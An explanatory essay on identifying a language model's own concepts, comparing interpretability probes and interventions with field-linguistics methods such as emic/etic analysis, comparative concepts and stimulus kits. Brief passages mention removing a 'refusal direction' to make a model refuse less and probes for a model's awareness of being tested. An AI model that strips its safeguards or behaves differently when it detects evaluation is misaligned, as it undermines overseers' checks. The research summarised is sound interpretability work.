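# Finding a Model's Own Concepts with the Methods of Field Linguistics

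## What would it mean for a model to have categories of its own?

A language model, the kind of computer program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, has learned from a large body of text to predict how a text continues. Researchers in interpretability, a branch of AI research, try to explain what happens inside such a program between input and output. They usually start from a human concept, such as truth, toxicity or number, and look for it in the model. The search can succeed even if the model uses different categories, because two ways of sorting may agree on most of the examples a researcher tries. Field linguists, who describe unfamiliar languages by working with their speakers, run a similar risk when they look for the categories of their own language in someone else's.

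Numbers are a simple case. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six language models from 2024 to rate the similarity of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999. The ratings mostly followed size, roughly as human judgements do, with a gap of ten counting for more between 10 and 20 than between 910 and 920. Size measured this way explained about 61% of the variation in the ratings, averaged over the models. A researcher looking only for the concept "number" could have missed that spelling also mattered. Edit distance, the number of characters one must add, delete or replace to turn one string into another, explained about 21% on its own. By this measure, 100 and 200 are one step apart. The two measures overlap somewhat, and together they explained about 73%. When the prompt explicitly marked the items as integers,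 the influence of spelling shrank but did not disappear.

The mixture can produce wrong answers. In a further test, the models needed a compound at about 785 parts per million and had to choose between a test tube at 685 and one at 791. The closer concentration is 791, but 685 shares more digits with the target. Over thousands of such problems, Llama-3.1-8b, a small model from Meta, chose the tube with more matching digits 36.86% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-4o did so 0.02% of the time. The test could not have shown this difference if the same tube had been closer in both size and spelling.

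### Activations, probes, features and interventions

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or short numbers. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of layers. Each layer adjusts each token's list based on the tokens before it. The model then uses the last token's list to compute a probability for every possible next token. An activation is the list of numbers the model computes at one layer while processing an input. Llama-3.1-8b has 32 layers, and its activations hold 4,096 numbers for each token.

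A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a researcher's labels from a model's activations. A linear probe, the usual kind, multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and sums the results plus a constant. Training finds weights that reproduce the labels. Marjieh and colleagues trained a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8b to predict how far apart two numbers are in size. Its output correlated at 0.92 with that distance and at 0.39 with edit distance, which it had not been trained to predict.

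A feature is a pattern in a model's activations that researchers treat as one unit of what the model represents. It may be a single neuron, a direction (a fixed mixture of many activation values), or a pattern found by a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns without labels to rebuild activations from a few active features at a time. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that the features it finds are not the only possible way to divide up a model's activity.

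In an intervention, a researcher changes a model's activations to see how its output changes. The researcher can delete a component, add a direction, or copy in activations from another input. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, cite a well-known example, a direction linked with refusal. Removing it made the model refuse far less often, and adding it made the model refuse more.

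### Three claims behind one label

A report that a model "represents toxicity" may mean any of three things. It may mean that a researcher can read the information from the activations, as when a probe trained on labelled examples does well on new ones. It may mean that the model uses the information, so that changing it changes the model's behavior. Or it may mean that the model groups together what people call toxic and separates it from everything else. Hu and colleagues describe inferring use from readability as a temptation of earlier probing work, and there is now good evidence that this inference can be wrong.

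One example is a model's representation of how expert its conversation partner is. In *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026), a probe read the partner's expertise best at layer 8, where the information had no causal effect. Injecting the same difference in activations past the midpoint of the network recovered most of the effect, and the influence began only near layer 36. The study used one model and 28 base conversations generated by that model, so the layer numbers may not generalize. But *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), which studied image models that count objects, found a similar mismatch and also the reverse. In the final layer, a probe could read the count accurately from the objects' activations, but replacing those activations no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, replacing them flipped the answer, although probes recovered little about the count.

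Even a successful intervention does not establish what the altered part does. Hu and colleagues give an example from neuroscience, in which silencing a song region in a zebra finch's brain disrupts singing at once, but permanently damaging the region disrupts it only temporarily. The difference arises because sudden silencing also disturbs downstream circuits. Similarly, when researchers delete a component of a language model, later components partly compensate, by an amount that varies with the input. So if removing a direction makes a model's output less toxic, the direction matters for toxic output, but it might represent anger, swearing, or some mixture that no one has thought to separate.

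The claim about grouping is the hardest to establish. Several research groups have trained probes to detect whether a model registers that someone is testing it. Their examples typically contrast standard test questions with ordinary chat messages, so a prompt's purpose and format vary together. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained such a probe on Llama-3.1-8B and then gave it everyday requests rewritten in test format. The probe classified 94.5% of them as tests, while a probe trained on data that broke the link between format and purpose classified only 7.2% as tests. Format and something close to purpose were therefore both readable from the same layer, and each probe picked up the distinction that its training examples rewarded. These results don't show which distinction the model itself uses, or whether it uses either.

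Cases where the candidate explanations predict different results help to decide between them. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reaches that conclusion for probes meant to detect truth, which cannot tell the true answer from the prescribed one if they were trained only on cases where a model complies. The test-tube problems provided such cases for number. They show that spelling affects some models' choices, but Marjieh and colleagues did not intervene on the activations, so we cannot tell from their work whether the spelling information that a probe reads causes the errors.

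A model-native concept is a distinction that a model itself draws and uses, whether or not people have a word for it. The word "uses" excludes the enormous number of ways to divide a model's activations on paper that make no difference to its computation. Pierucci and colleagues require that the internal structure track some regularity across a range of contexts and take part in the model's computation or output in a reproducible way.

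### Human concepts and machine concepts

In 2022 Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, published a simple picture of how human and machine concepts relate. It shows two overlapping sets, H for the concepts that humans have and M for those that machines have. Some human concepts lie outside M, and some machine concepts may lie outside H. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, a position paper by Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), builds on this picture. Hewitt and colleagues expect that even the concepts in the overlap will turn out to differ when examined carefully. For example, in 2017 researchers at OpenAI found a single unit in a network whose activity followed the positive or negative tone of texts reasonably well, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would rather write "sentiment" with a small M attached, as a reminder that the machine's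 version probably differs from the human one in ways that nobody has examined.

They worry about confirmation bias, because people who study networks want to find human-like things in them, and a familiar name makes a finding look more complete than it is. They propose new words for machine concepts, including words whose meaning a model learns through training.

The paper takes it as a premise that humans and machines divide up the world differently, and does not try to prove it. It does answer the objection that the overlap has grown quickly as models have improved and that larger models will close the remaining gap. It replies that a meaningless change of one word in a prompt can still change an answer drastically, and that systems that outperform people will tend to have concepts that people lack. The number study gives some support to each side. The rate of test-tube errors fell from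 36.86% in the smaller Llama model to 11.38% in the larger one, Llama-3.1-70b. But GPT-4o, which made almost no such errors, did not arrange numbers more tidily by size, since edit distance explained about 36% of the variation in its similarity ratings, against 11% for the larger Llama.

Another objection is that existing language is enough, since we can always describe a new concept in more words. Hewitt and colleagues accept that a description may exist for any machine concept, but reply that a long one is awkward to use and to combine with other words. They seem right to accept this, and it means that a model-native concept without a name may still be describable.

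All the concepts in M are the model's "own", including those it shares with H. If a model distinguishes singular from plural nouns exactly as a grammarian does, and uses the distinction to choose the next verb, then the distinction is the model's own as well as the grammarian's. Pierucci and colleagues make this explicit in their version of the picture, which leaves out human concepts that the model lacks, so that the part people can interpret lies wholly inside the model-native space.

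The overlap is also where most researchers have looked, since a probe needs labels and people supply them. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, a survey of methods for describing a model's internal parts in words, warn that a fixed list of concepts can miss new representations a model has learned. Because a search that starts from human concepts will mostly return human concepts, the familiarity of published findings is poor evidence about how much of M lies outside H.

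### Emic and etic

In 1954, the American linguist Kenneth Pike (1912–2000) coined the terms "etic" for an observer's categories and "emic" for those of the system under study. Pike had first gone to live among Mixtec speakers in southern Mexico in 1935. Headland (2004) recounts in the biographical memoir *Kenneth Lee Pike* that Pike began learning their language without sharing any other language with them.

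The terms "emic" and "etic" are the endings of "phonemic" and "phonetic". Phonetics describes the sounds of human speech in general, with a notation meant to cover every language. Phonemics studies which differences in sound distinguish words within one language. Mostowlansky and Rota (2020) give English examples in *Emic and etic*. Replacing the first sound of "rip" with an l produces a different word, so r and l are separate phonemes in English. A Scot and a Londoner pronounce the r in "great" differently, and a phonetician can record the difference, but the word stays the same.

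Pike extended the idea from sounds to all behaviour. In an etic description, the researcher applies categories prepared in advance in order to compare many cultures. In an emic description, the researcher studies one culture at a time and tries to discover the distinctions its members treat as significant, consciously or not. If two speeches in a parliament are identical word for word, but one is meant to pass a bill and the other to delay it, they are the same act etically but different acts emically. Pike valued both standpoints and saw the etic one as a step towards the emic. He also held that a scholar's etic categories have no special standing, because they are the emic categories of a scientific community. The anthropologist Marvin Harris later used the words differently. He defended etic analysis as the objective part of a science of culture, based on agreement among scientists whether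 or not the people studied would accept it. Pike's sense is the useful one here because it treats the observer's categories as provisional.

In language models, a probe's label is an etic category. "Toxic" comes from outside the model and lets researchers compare many models on one scale. The category is also emic if the model uses the distinction. The difference between the two r's in "great" corresponds to the partner's expertise at layer 8, because an observer with the right instrument can detect it but it has no effect at that point. Swapping "rip" for "lip" corresponds to an intervention, since the investigator changes one thing and checks whether the result changes for the system under study. Linguists and interpretability researchers both arrive with categories that work well in familiar settings, and both can collect a lot of orderly data before they notice that the categories do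 not fit the language or model they are studying.

Unlike an unknown community, a language model learned from human text, and its developers then trained it further on human instructions and preferences. Pierucci and colleagues therefore expect its concepts to overlap heavily with human ones, and Feldhus and Kopf think a model probably cannot represent a concept that is absent from its training data. *Toward Cultural Interpretability* (2024), an earlier proposal to bring linguistic anthropology to the study of these models, also starts from the fact that a system trained on human linguistic behaviour will pick up representations of human culture. Many human labels should therefore fit the model's concepts. But the same training makes a poor fit harder to notice, because the model uses human words fluently whether or not its concepts match them. Human text may even cause the mismatch. For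 example, 911 can be a quantity in one sentence and a telephone number in the next, and a model that learns numbers from text has to handle both.

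## How do linguists' own categories get into their descriptions of other languages?

People can impose their own categories on a foreign language as soon as they hear its sounds. In *Handbook of American Indian Languages* (1911), the anthropologist Franz Boas discussed a sound in Pawnee, a language of the American Great Plains, that observers heard at different times as l, r, n or d. Some writers took such reports as evidence that speakers of "primitive" languages pronounced words less accurately than Europeans did. Boas answered that the Pawnee were always making the same sound, a very weak r, which varied no more than the English r does in "broth", "mother" and "where". Observers heard it as whichever of their own sounds it most resembled each time.

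Boas added that one could often guess a recorder's nationality from the symbols they chose. Speakers of North Pacific coast languages also heard English through the sounds of their own languages. Those languages have several sounds roughly like tl, cl and gl, and their speakers heard the English word "close" differently at different times.

### Word lists, questions and glosses

Boas's handbook grew out of a plan to revise an older guide by J. W. Powell, which contained printed schedules for fieldworkers to fill in. The schedules had room only for what their author had thought to ask. Fieldworkers used them to collect many vocabularies over about twenty years, but according to Boas the essential features of the languages' morphology (how they build words) remained unknown.

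Linguists still compare vocabularies using standard lists of basic meanings, such as the Swadesh lists. Haspelmath (2010), in *Comparative concepts and descriptive categories in crosslinguistic studies*, points out that linguists who make such simple comparisons assume one word for each meaning. But a word often overlaps in meaning with several words of another language, and each of those overlaps with several words of the first. The linguistic anthropologist John Lucy has made a related complaint about research on colour words.

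Once a translation is in the list, a linguist can easily mistake it for the meaning. Reiner (2021), in *Comparative concepts are not a different kind of thing*, gives an example from two closely related languages. Dutch "middag" and German "Mittag" both fit the gloss, or short translation, "time of the day that includes noon", but only the Dutch word also covers the afternoon. Glosses of grammatical forms can mislead in the same way. "Will come" is a correct gloss for both Spanish "vendrá" and "qweda" in Lezgian, a language of the Caucasus. But of the two future forms, only the Spanish one is also used for things that are probably true, and only the Lezgian one for things that happen habitually.

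A linguist's question can also prompt an answer that seems to confirm the linguist's category. Suppose a linguist asks a Japanese speaker how to say "the book that the student bought". The speaker puts the clause "student bought" directly in front of "book", and the linguist records it as a relative clause, one that narrows down which book the speaker means. Haspelmath notes that Japanese speakers use the same construction for "the fact that the student bought the book" and "the sound of someone knocking at the door". Several specialists therefore describe it as a single noun-modifying construction and don't treat relative clauses as a separate category in Japanese. A linguist who asked only for translations of English relative clauses would get a good translation every time and have no reason to suspect that the construction had other uses.

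Linguists can also miss a construction because of how they ask about it. *On the right of being a comparative concept* (Lander and Arkadiev 2016) discusses non-restrictive relative clauses, which add a comment about someone already identified, as in "Mary, who invited him to the party". West Circassian, a language of the northwest Caucasus, at first seemed to lack them. When linguists asked for relative clauses attached to personal names, speakers stressed that other people had the same name, so the clause picked out the right person. Yet the linguists' collection of West Circassian texts contained occasional non-restrictive clauses, including one about an epic hero's horse. The case shows that elicitation, or asking speakers for sentences, can give a different picture from ordinary use. It does not show how strongly a question primes its answer, because Lander and Arkadiev did not vary the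 wording of their questions. Translation questions also require a contact language, one that linguist and speaker share, although Pike began his work with Mixtec speakers without one.

### Grammatical terms from Europe

Well into the nineteenth century, scholars used the six cases of Latin to describe languages that have no cases. The English name "John" had a nominative and an accusative, both "John", a dative "to John", a genitive "of John", an ablative "from John" and a vocative "O John". These were poor descriptions of English, because "John" has the same form in all six. But as Haspelmath says, a reader could still use them to tell acceptable expressions from unacceptable ones, so a description can get the facts right even when its categories come from another language.

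Boas thought that the many attempts to present American languages in the form of European grammars had obscured how those languages worked. He wanted each language described in its own terms, with categories that "depend entirely on the inner form of each language". Mackert notes in *The roots of Franz Boas' view of linguistic categories* that the term "inner form" goes back to Wilhelm von Humboldt. The handbook's grammatical sketches draw on texts, where a linguist can find distinctions that nobody thought to ask about.

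The older habit continued. From the 1960s, many linguists followed Noam Chomsky's generative grammar, which treats grammatical categories as part of an inborn universal grammar. If the categories are inborn, it makes sense to look for adjectives or subjects in every language. But early generative grammarians took their categories from traditional grammar and tried them first on English, then on other languages. Haspelmath considers the universal view coherent, but says a century of research has not produced the fixed list of recurring categories one would expect from it.

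### Why categories do not carry over

Haspelmath's 2010 article gives an argument for Boas's demand. A linguist needs categories to describe a language, because nobody can list all of its acceptable sentences. The linguist decides what belongs in a category using criteria such as the endings a word takes or the phrase a verb agrees with. These criteria are features of the particular language, and many are missing from other languages, so a test based on agreement, for example, can't be used in a language that has no agreement.

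Using different tests in different languages does not solve the problem, because there is no principled way to decide which tests count, and linguists tend to choose those that give the result they favour. Haspelmath mentions disputes over whether the Thai word "dii" ("good") is a verb or an adjective, and whether French "je" and "tu" are pronouns or agreement markers. More data will not settle such disputes, because the answer depends on the choice of tests. He concludes that the Russian Dative and the Korean Dative are separate descriptive categories, each defined by the patterns of its own language, and that linguists cannot equate them just because they have the same name and similar uses.

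Haspelmath (2018), in *How comparative concepts and descriptive linguistic categories are different*, uses the subject as an example. In German, one can define the Subject as the nominative phrase that the verb agrees with. In "Den Hund sieht der Mann" ("The man sees the dog"), the dog comes first, but "der Mann" is the Subject because the article "der" marks it as nominative and the verb would change from "sieht" to "sehen" if there were several men.

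English has little case marking, so linguists commonly use another test, called raising. "The dog is in the house" can become "I believe the dog to be in the house", and the phrase that moves into the position after "believe" is the Subject. Agreement also identifies "the dog" as the Subject here, since "is" agrees with it.

The two tests give different Subjects for "There are two unicorns in the garden". The verb "are" agrees with "two unicorns", so that phrase is the Subject by the agreement test. But "there" is the Subject by the raising test, because one can say "I believe there to be two unicorns in the garden". Grammarians of English have good reason to use the raising test, since they would otherwise need another name for the category that includes both "the dog" and "there". However, they are then using a different test from the one used for German. A linguist who compared the two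 languages only on sentences where the tests agree, such as those about dogs and houses, would not notice the difference.

William Croft's *Comparative Concepts* gives an example of categories differing in more ordinary sentences. Speakers of Guaraní, a language spoken mainly in Paraguay, use verbal inflection both for events, as in "She ran", and for properties, as in "She is smart". Speakers of Avar, a language of the Caucasus, use it only for events. For properties they use a copula, a linking word like "is", as they also do in sentences like "She is a doctor". Croft regards each language's categories as historical individuals. The English Adjective class arose during the history of English and will end when people stop using the constructions that define it. Even a very similar class in an unrelated language is a different individual.

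This seems to make comparison impossible, and American linguists in Boas's tradition did largely neglect comparison. Haspelmath's solution is the comparative concept, which linguists define in order to compare languages, without claiming that any language contains it. Its definition can use only notions that apply to every language, such as meanings, general formal notions like "precede", and other comparative concepts. As a comparative concept, a subject is the single participant of a verb like "fall" or the agent of a verb like "kill". A dative case is a marker on words that includes among its uses marking the recipient of something handed over, provided that the thing handed over is marked differently. Haspelmath writes descriptive categories with a capital letter and comparative concepts without one. He says that the Russian Dative "matches" the concept dative, but he does not call it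 an instance of it.

### Are comparative concepts really separate?

Haspelmath's original reason for avoiding the word "instance" was that the Russian Dative has many properties that the definition of a dative leaves out. The linguist Östen Dahl objected that an instance normally has more properties than its type, and in 2018 Haspelmath accepted this. He then emphasized instead that linguists define a descriptive category by its place among the constructions of one language, and a comparative concept by meaning or form that they can identify in any language. Russian speakers use the Dative for recipients, but in his view that use does not define the category within Russian.

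Reiner replies to this defence by treating both categories and concepts as sets of properties. On her definition, one set instantiates another when it contains every property of the other and at least one more. Dative forms in Russian, Finnish, Korean and Turkish all mark recipients in the way the concept dative requires, and all have further properties. The Turkish form, for example, can also mark a person whom someone causes to do something. All four forms therefore instantiate the concept, and Reiner concludes that the concept is a cross-linguistic category at a more abstract level. She also rejects the idea that comparative concepts are special because linguists made them up, since in her view people make up all classes.

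Haspelmath has another objection to treating descriptive categories as instances. Finnish speakers normally use their Present tense where English speakers would use a future, and he thinks it would be odd to call the Finnish Present an instance of both present and future tense. Reiner's scheme allows one form to be an instance of several concepts. Haspelmath had granted in 2010 that such a classification was logically possible, though he thought it would only obscure matters.

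Reiner seems right that, on her definition, the Russian Dative is an instance of the concept. But the definition gives no reason to expect its instances to be similar in other ways, and Haspelmath warns against that expectation on practical grounds. His example is Chamorro, a language of the Mariana Islands. One linguist described Chamorro words with meanings like "big" as part of "Class II", and another argued that they were adjectives. If the second label were a discovery about Chamorro, it should have led to further properties of these words, but Haspelmath says it did not. So a linguist who accepts Reiner's terminology still has to investigate each form in full.

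Lander and Arkadiev accept that the distinction is valid but deny that comparative concepts are independent of descriptive categories. They argue that linguists form comparative concepts from patterns they already know and usually drop concepts that seem irrelevant to grammar. For example, Dante sorted the Romance languages by their word for "yes", a comparison no one in linguistics pursues today. Haspelmath replies that many useful comparative concepts, such as the separate points on a map of possible meanings, have no place in the description of any language. Conversely, a term such as "word" may work well within particular languages although nobody has found a definition that works for all of them. These examples show that some notions are useful for comparison but not description, and others for description but not comparison. They do not refute Lander and Arkadiev's claim about where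 most comparative concepts come from.

Lander and Arkadiev also doubt that anyone can describe a language without prior expectations. What linguists know about other languages affects what they ask and how they sort the answers, so they should state their assumptions. Even Boas gave his contributors a general plan for presenting each grammar.

Himmelmann (2021), in *Against trivializing language description (and comparison)*, goes further and argues that good description requires comparison. In Wooi, a language of Indonesian New Guinea, speakers can put a pronoun after a name, so that "John they" means "John and associates". An earlier description therefore labelled the pronoun a marker of such groups. That label doesn't fit every example, because speakers also say "Agus you" when addressing one man, and "old person they" for "the old people". Comparison helped Himmelmann correct the label.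 He listed the properties of similar pronouns in other languages to check in Wooi, and the Wooi construction has seven of the twelve he prints.

Haspelmath agrees that categories from other languages often make a good starting point, so he and Himmelmann are closer on the practical question than Himmelmann's title suggests. The Wooi case supports using outside categories to generate questions, but not assuming the answers, since five of the twelve properties were absent.

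### Measuring a language with an outside label

With a comparative concept, linguists can test general claims without first agreeing on how to analyse each language. For example, one claim is that in every language with a dative and an accusative case, the dative marker is at least as long as the accusative marker. A linguist testing this claim would include the Finnish Allative, which fits the definition of a dative despite its name. They would leave out the Dative-Accusative of Nivkh, a language of the Russian Far East, because it does not mark recipients.

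Whether a language is found to have a category depends on how the linguist defines it. Rachel Nordlinger and Louisa Sadler reported that Guaraní has tense markers on nouns, and Judith Tonhauser denied it. Nordlinger and Sadler counted any marker that affects how listeners place its host word in time. Tonhauser's narrower definition excluded markers that express a change of state. Haspelmath sees no contradiction, because a comparative concept can be more or less useful but not right or wrong. It is therefore important to report the definition along with the finding.

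A correct measurement can still mislead someone who ignores the language's own grammar. Words that count as adjectives by their meaning come before the noun in Hausa, a West African language in which modifiers otherwise tend to follow the noun. Lander and Arkadiev explain that "small children" is literally "small-of children", built like "money-of Audu" for "Audu's money". Grammatically, "children" modifies "small", so the phrase follows the usual Hausa order even though the adjective comes first.

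The same caution applies to the statement that the subject normally precedes the object in Mandarin Chinese. Randy LaPolla, who has argued that Chinese has neither category, objects that readers will take this to mean that the categories determine word order. Haspelmath answers that the statement is true of Mandarin if "subject" and "object" are used as comparative concepts, but that it is not a rule of Mandarin grammar. An outside label can therefore describe a language accurately without being one of the language's own categories, and a probe's label might describe a model in the same way.

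## How do stimulus kits bring out the categories of an unfamiliar language?

Asking for a translation can suggest the linguist's own categories to speakers, so many fieldworkers instead show them drawings, video clips or objects and ask them to describe what they see. They often use a stimulus kit, a fixed set of such items that different researchers can take to speakers of different languages. The researcher then looks for items that speakers describe with the same word, without having told them how to group the items.

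English and Korean words for putting things together show how this works. *Early Sensitivity to Language-Specific Spatial Categories in English and Korean* (Choi, McDonough and colleagues, 1999) describes how adults use them. English speakers usually use a word such as "in" or "on" to say where an object ends up, while Korean speakers put that information in the verb. The table covers eight actions, with the Korean verbs in dictionary form.

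| Action | English | Korean |
|---|---|---|
| Putting a cassette in its case | in | kkita |
| Putting a pen in its cap | in | kkita |
| Putting one Lego piece on another | on | kkita |
| Putting a ring on a finger | on | kkita |
| Putting an apple in a bowl | in | nehta |
| Putting a loose ring on a pole | on | nehta |
| Putting a cup on a table | on | nohta |
| Putting a magnet on a refrigerator | on | pwuchita |

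English speakers say "in" when one object ends up inside the other and "on" when it touches the outside. Korean speakers use "kkita" for the first four actions, which English speakers divide between "in" and "on". Choi and colleagues gloss the verb roughly as making one thing fit tightly or interlock with another. They say Korean has no word comparable in meaning to "in".

The choice of actions affects which glosses seem right. If a linguist had asked only about the cassette and the cup, "kkita" and "nohta" would have matched "in" and "on" exactly, and "in" would have looked like a good gloss for "kkita". The Lego pieces and the apple rule out this gloss because they separate tightness from containment. *A Guide to Stimulus-Based Elicitation for Semantic Categories* (Majid, 2011) uses the term "etic grid" for a set of stimuli that varies in known ways. The researcher plots the speakers' own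 (emic) groupings on this grid. *Semantic typology* (Moore, Donelson and colleagues, 2015) compares such grids to the vowel chart of the International Phonetic Alphabet, which arranges vowels by frontness, openness and lip rounding.

The plot shows which things speakers apply a word to (its extension), but it does not directly show the word's meaning. Linguists disagree about what "kkita" means. Kawachi (2007), in *Korean putting verbs do not categorize space contrastively*, argues that the verb describes sliding one object along the side of another with friction. Chang, Choi and Ko, in *Why loose rings can be tight*, found that the objects themselves matter. Korean-speaking adults who saw tight and loose versions of the same actions used tight-fit verbs only 17 percentage points more often for the tight versions. Speakers always used such verbs for a ring, even a loose one. When an animated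 robot stacked two blocks, adults were more likely to choose a tight-fit verb if the lower block had Lego-like knobs, although the shape, movement and friction were otherwise the same. So "tight fit" may be another outside label that matches the speakers' category on most of the obvious examples.

### Choosing what to show

Majid's procedure starts with a question about a domain such as number, colour or space. For example, some languages have a dual form for two things and a paucal form for a few, as well as a singular and a plural. A linguist might want to know whether the paucal can refer to two things, whether it means exactly four, and at what quantity speakers switch to the plural. To find out, they could ask several speakers to describe pictures of various objects in different quantities.

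A linguist could also start with a form, such as the Instrumental case in the Slavic languages, and trace its uses. This works well when the forms have a common ancestor. With unrelated languages, the linguist faces Haspelmath's problem that tests do not carry over from one language to another. The linguist would also overlook languages that express the same meanings with a preposition or a verb. Starting with a domain is therefore easier when comparing many languages, although it has its own problems.

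The researcher next decides what should vary. Majid suggests looking at the distinctions other languages make, reading texts in the language under study, and asking speakers to list all the kinds of a thing. Children's mistakes are another source of ideas. In *The semantic categories of cutting and breaking events*, Majid, Bowerman and colleagues (2007) give examples from toddlers learning English, who said "open" for breaking the leg off a doll and "cut" while pulling apart a piece of grapefruit. Adults who speak other languages might group events this way, so the researchers filmed people opening boxes and peeling fruit as well as cutting and breaking things.

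A kit can't cover everything, because people can distinguish millions of colours and speakers get bored. Majid estimates that a set of 60 items takes about 15 minutes per speaker, or up to an hour with follow-up questions. In longer sessions, speakers may also start repeating the same few responses.

Researchers may also choose items that vary only in the ways their own language makes familiar. In *‘Natural Concepts’ in the Spatial Topological Domain*, Levinson and Meira (2003) acknowledge this danger in their own method. They think researchers can reduce it by testing a kit repeatedly, in teams whose members have long experience of the languages they will study. Moore and colleagues add that researchers should revise the grid after studying each language more closely, then repeat the study.

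### Collecting and coding the descriptions

Speakers don't always pay attention to what the researcher had in mind. In the 1960s, psychologists studying visual illusions reported that people in some communities said more about the white border of a photograph than about the picture. Majid recommends beginning with two or three practice items that are not meant to test anything. Trajectoire, Vuillermet and Kopecka's video kit about paths of motion (in Lahaussois and Vuillermet 2019), begins with two training clips, followed by 55 target clips and 19 fillers. It comes in three different orders to limit the effects of routine.

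Before recording descriptions, the linguist should also check that speakers can identify the objects in a picture. One drawing in a widely used spatial kit shows an apple inside a ring. A speaker who recognizes the ring may say that the apple is "in" it, but someone who takes the ring for a plate may say "on". If all the speakers of one language saw a plate, the linguist might wrongly conclude that their language classifies the scene differently from other languages.

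Speakers can recognize every object in a stimulus and still describe different relations between them. Levinson and Meira showed a goldfish in a bowl to speakers of Tiriyó, a language of Brazil and Surinam that has a special word for being in water. Some speakers used that word, locating the fish relative to the water, and others used an ordinary word for "in", locating it relative to the bowl. Their different answers therefore don't show that they disagree about what the words mean.

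The simplest task is free description, in which speakers say what they see in their own words. A linguist can also ask for judgements, such as whether a certain word fits a picture. Judgements are less reliable. Speakers sometimes reject a sentence because it breaks a rule of correct usage, or accept one they would normally reject because they have been asked about it several times. In work from 1978, the linguist William Labov showed people line drawings of containers. Some described the containers freely, and the names they used formed a perfectly regular scale, in which one choice of name implied others. When Labov asked whether a drawing could be called a "cup" or a "mug", the answers were much less regular. Other researchers have found cases where names and judgements agree.

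Majid advises collecting all the free descriptions before asking for any judgements, because asking about words makes speakers think about the language and perhaps answer strategically. Judgements can then be very useful for working out how words differ in meaning. Levinson and Meira asked four speakers of Yélî Dnye, a language of Papua New Guinea, about clothes pinned to a line. Two used the word "p:uu" and two used "'nedê", which on its own would have looked like a simple disagreement. When the researchers asked about the alternative, those who had said "'nedê" also accepted "p:uu", but those who had said "p:uu" did not accept "'nedê". Levinson and Meira infer that "p:uu" means "attached" in general and "'nedê" means "attached by spiking".

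The researcher's presence can affect the answers too, because people often simplify their speech for someone who is not a native speaker. A matching game largely avoids this. Two speakers sit on either side of a screen, each with the same set of pictures. One, the director, describes a picture so that the other, the matcher, can find it. They can discuss it for as long as they like, and at the end they remove the screen and compare their cards. The speakers are trying to find the right picture, so they are unlikely to think much about which words are correct. Moore and colleagues report that one team had 53 pairs of speakers across 11 languages play the game with pictures of a ball and a chair. However, the conversations vary more than ordinary descriptions, which makes them harder to interpret, and the researcher has to organize two people at once.

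Majid recommends recording the answers, because speakers may use simpler sentences if they see a linguist struggling to write everything down. The linguist then transcribes the answers and sets aside any that describe something else, such as "the table is under the cup" when the question was about the cup. The linguist should also label first answers separately from later ones. The linguist can put the answers in a spreadsheet with a row for each picture and a column for each speaker, then sort the rows by word to see which pictures speakers described with the same word. Majid also recommends statistical analysis, since people easily see patterns that are not there.

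### What three kits have found

The World Color Survey began in 1976 to test Brent Berlin and Paul Kay's conclusion, from a study of 20 languages, that colour words everywhere draw on a small set of universal categories. Critics had objected that the sample was too small and that all the speakers also knew English. According to Kay and Cook's *World Color Survey*, the new survey covered 110 unwritten languages, with an average of 24 speakers each. The kit had 330 coloured chips, with 40 hues at eight levels of lightness and ten chips from white through grey to black. Fieldworkers showed the chips one at a time in a fixed, scrambled order and asked for a short name for each. They then showed the whole palette and asked for the best example of each basic colour word.

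John Lucy had argued that the older method guaranteed that researchers would find universals, because they decided which colour each foreign category counted as and could easily make it fit. Kay and Regier (2003) used the survey data for a test that did not depend on that decision. They calculated the centre of each named category from the chips that speakers had included in it. Then they made 1,000 artificial versions of the survey, each time shifting every language's categories by a random amount around the circle of hues. The real centres were closer together than those in any of the artificial versions. This is strong evidence that languages do not divide up the chips arbitrarily, though Kay and Cook acknowledge that a few languages depart from the general pattern.

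Melissa Bowerman and Eric Pederson developed the spatial kit that includes the apple and the ring. It has 71 line drawings, and the researcher asks a question such as "Where is the cup?" about each one. Many scholars had assumed that notions such as "in", "on" and "under" are universal and that all languages have simple words for them. Levinson and Meira used the kit with speakers of nine unrelated languages. In one of these, Tiriyó, speakers used 16 different adpositions, a term that covers prepositions and similar words placed after the noun. One meant roughly "astraddle", for something that hangs down on both sides of its support. The adposition that covered the most pictures meant "attached to". Several speakers accepted it for chewing gum stuck to a table, which an English speaker would describe as "on" the table.

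Levinson and Meira compared four of the languages on one chart and found no two pictures in the "in" and "on" areas that all four languages grouped together. The only group of three pictures that all four shared was a set of "under" scenes. The number of speakers ranged from one for Lavukaleve to 26 for Basque, so some of the detail may be unreliable. But even a small sample can refute a claim about all languages, and these results count against the idea that everyone shares the English categories.

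There are limits to how much languages vary, however. Bowerman and Pederson compared about 40 languages and found that many of the pictures form a scale from full containment to resting on a surface. If a language uses its word for "on" for a ring on a finger, for example, it also uses that word for a picture on a wall. *"Natural concepts" revisited in the spatial-topological domain* found substantial agreement among speakers of Dutch, English, French, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin and Spanish on the best examples of their spatial words. The result may not extend to languages outside this sample, such as Tiriyó, but it suggests that a researcher who uses only very clear examples could miss large differences in where categories end.

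For the kit on cutting and breaking, researchers showed 61 video clips to speakers of 28 languages, about three speakers per language. The researchers knew the languages well and gave instructions in them rather than in a contact language. For each of the 1,830 possible pairs of clips, Majid and colleagues then checked whether any speaker of a given language had used the same verb for both. They used the results to build a map that placed clips close together if they often shared a verb.

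In most languages, the clips of opening and peeling fell into separate categories from those of cutting and breaking. The researchers could discover this only because they had included clips from outside the domain they were studying. Within the domain, the most important difference was how predictable the place of separation was. It is very predictable when someone slices a carrot with a knife, and hard to predict when someone smashes a plate with a hammer.

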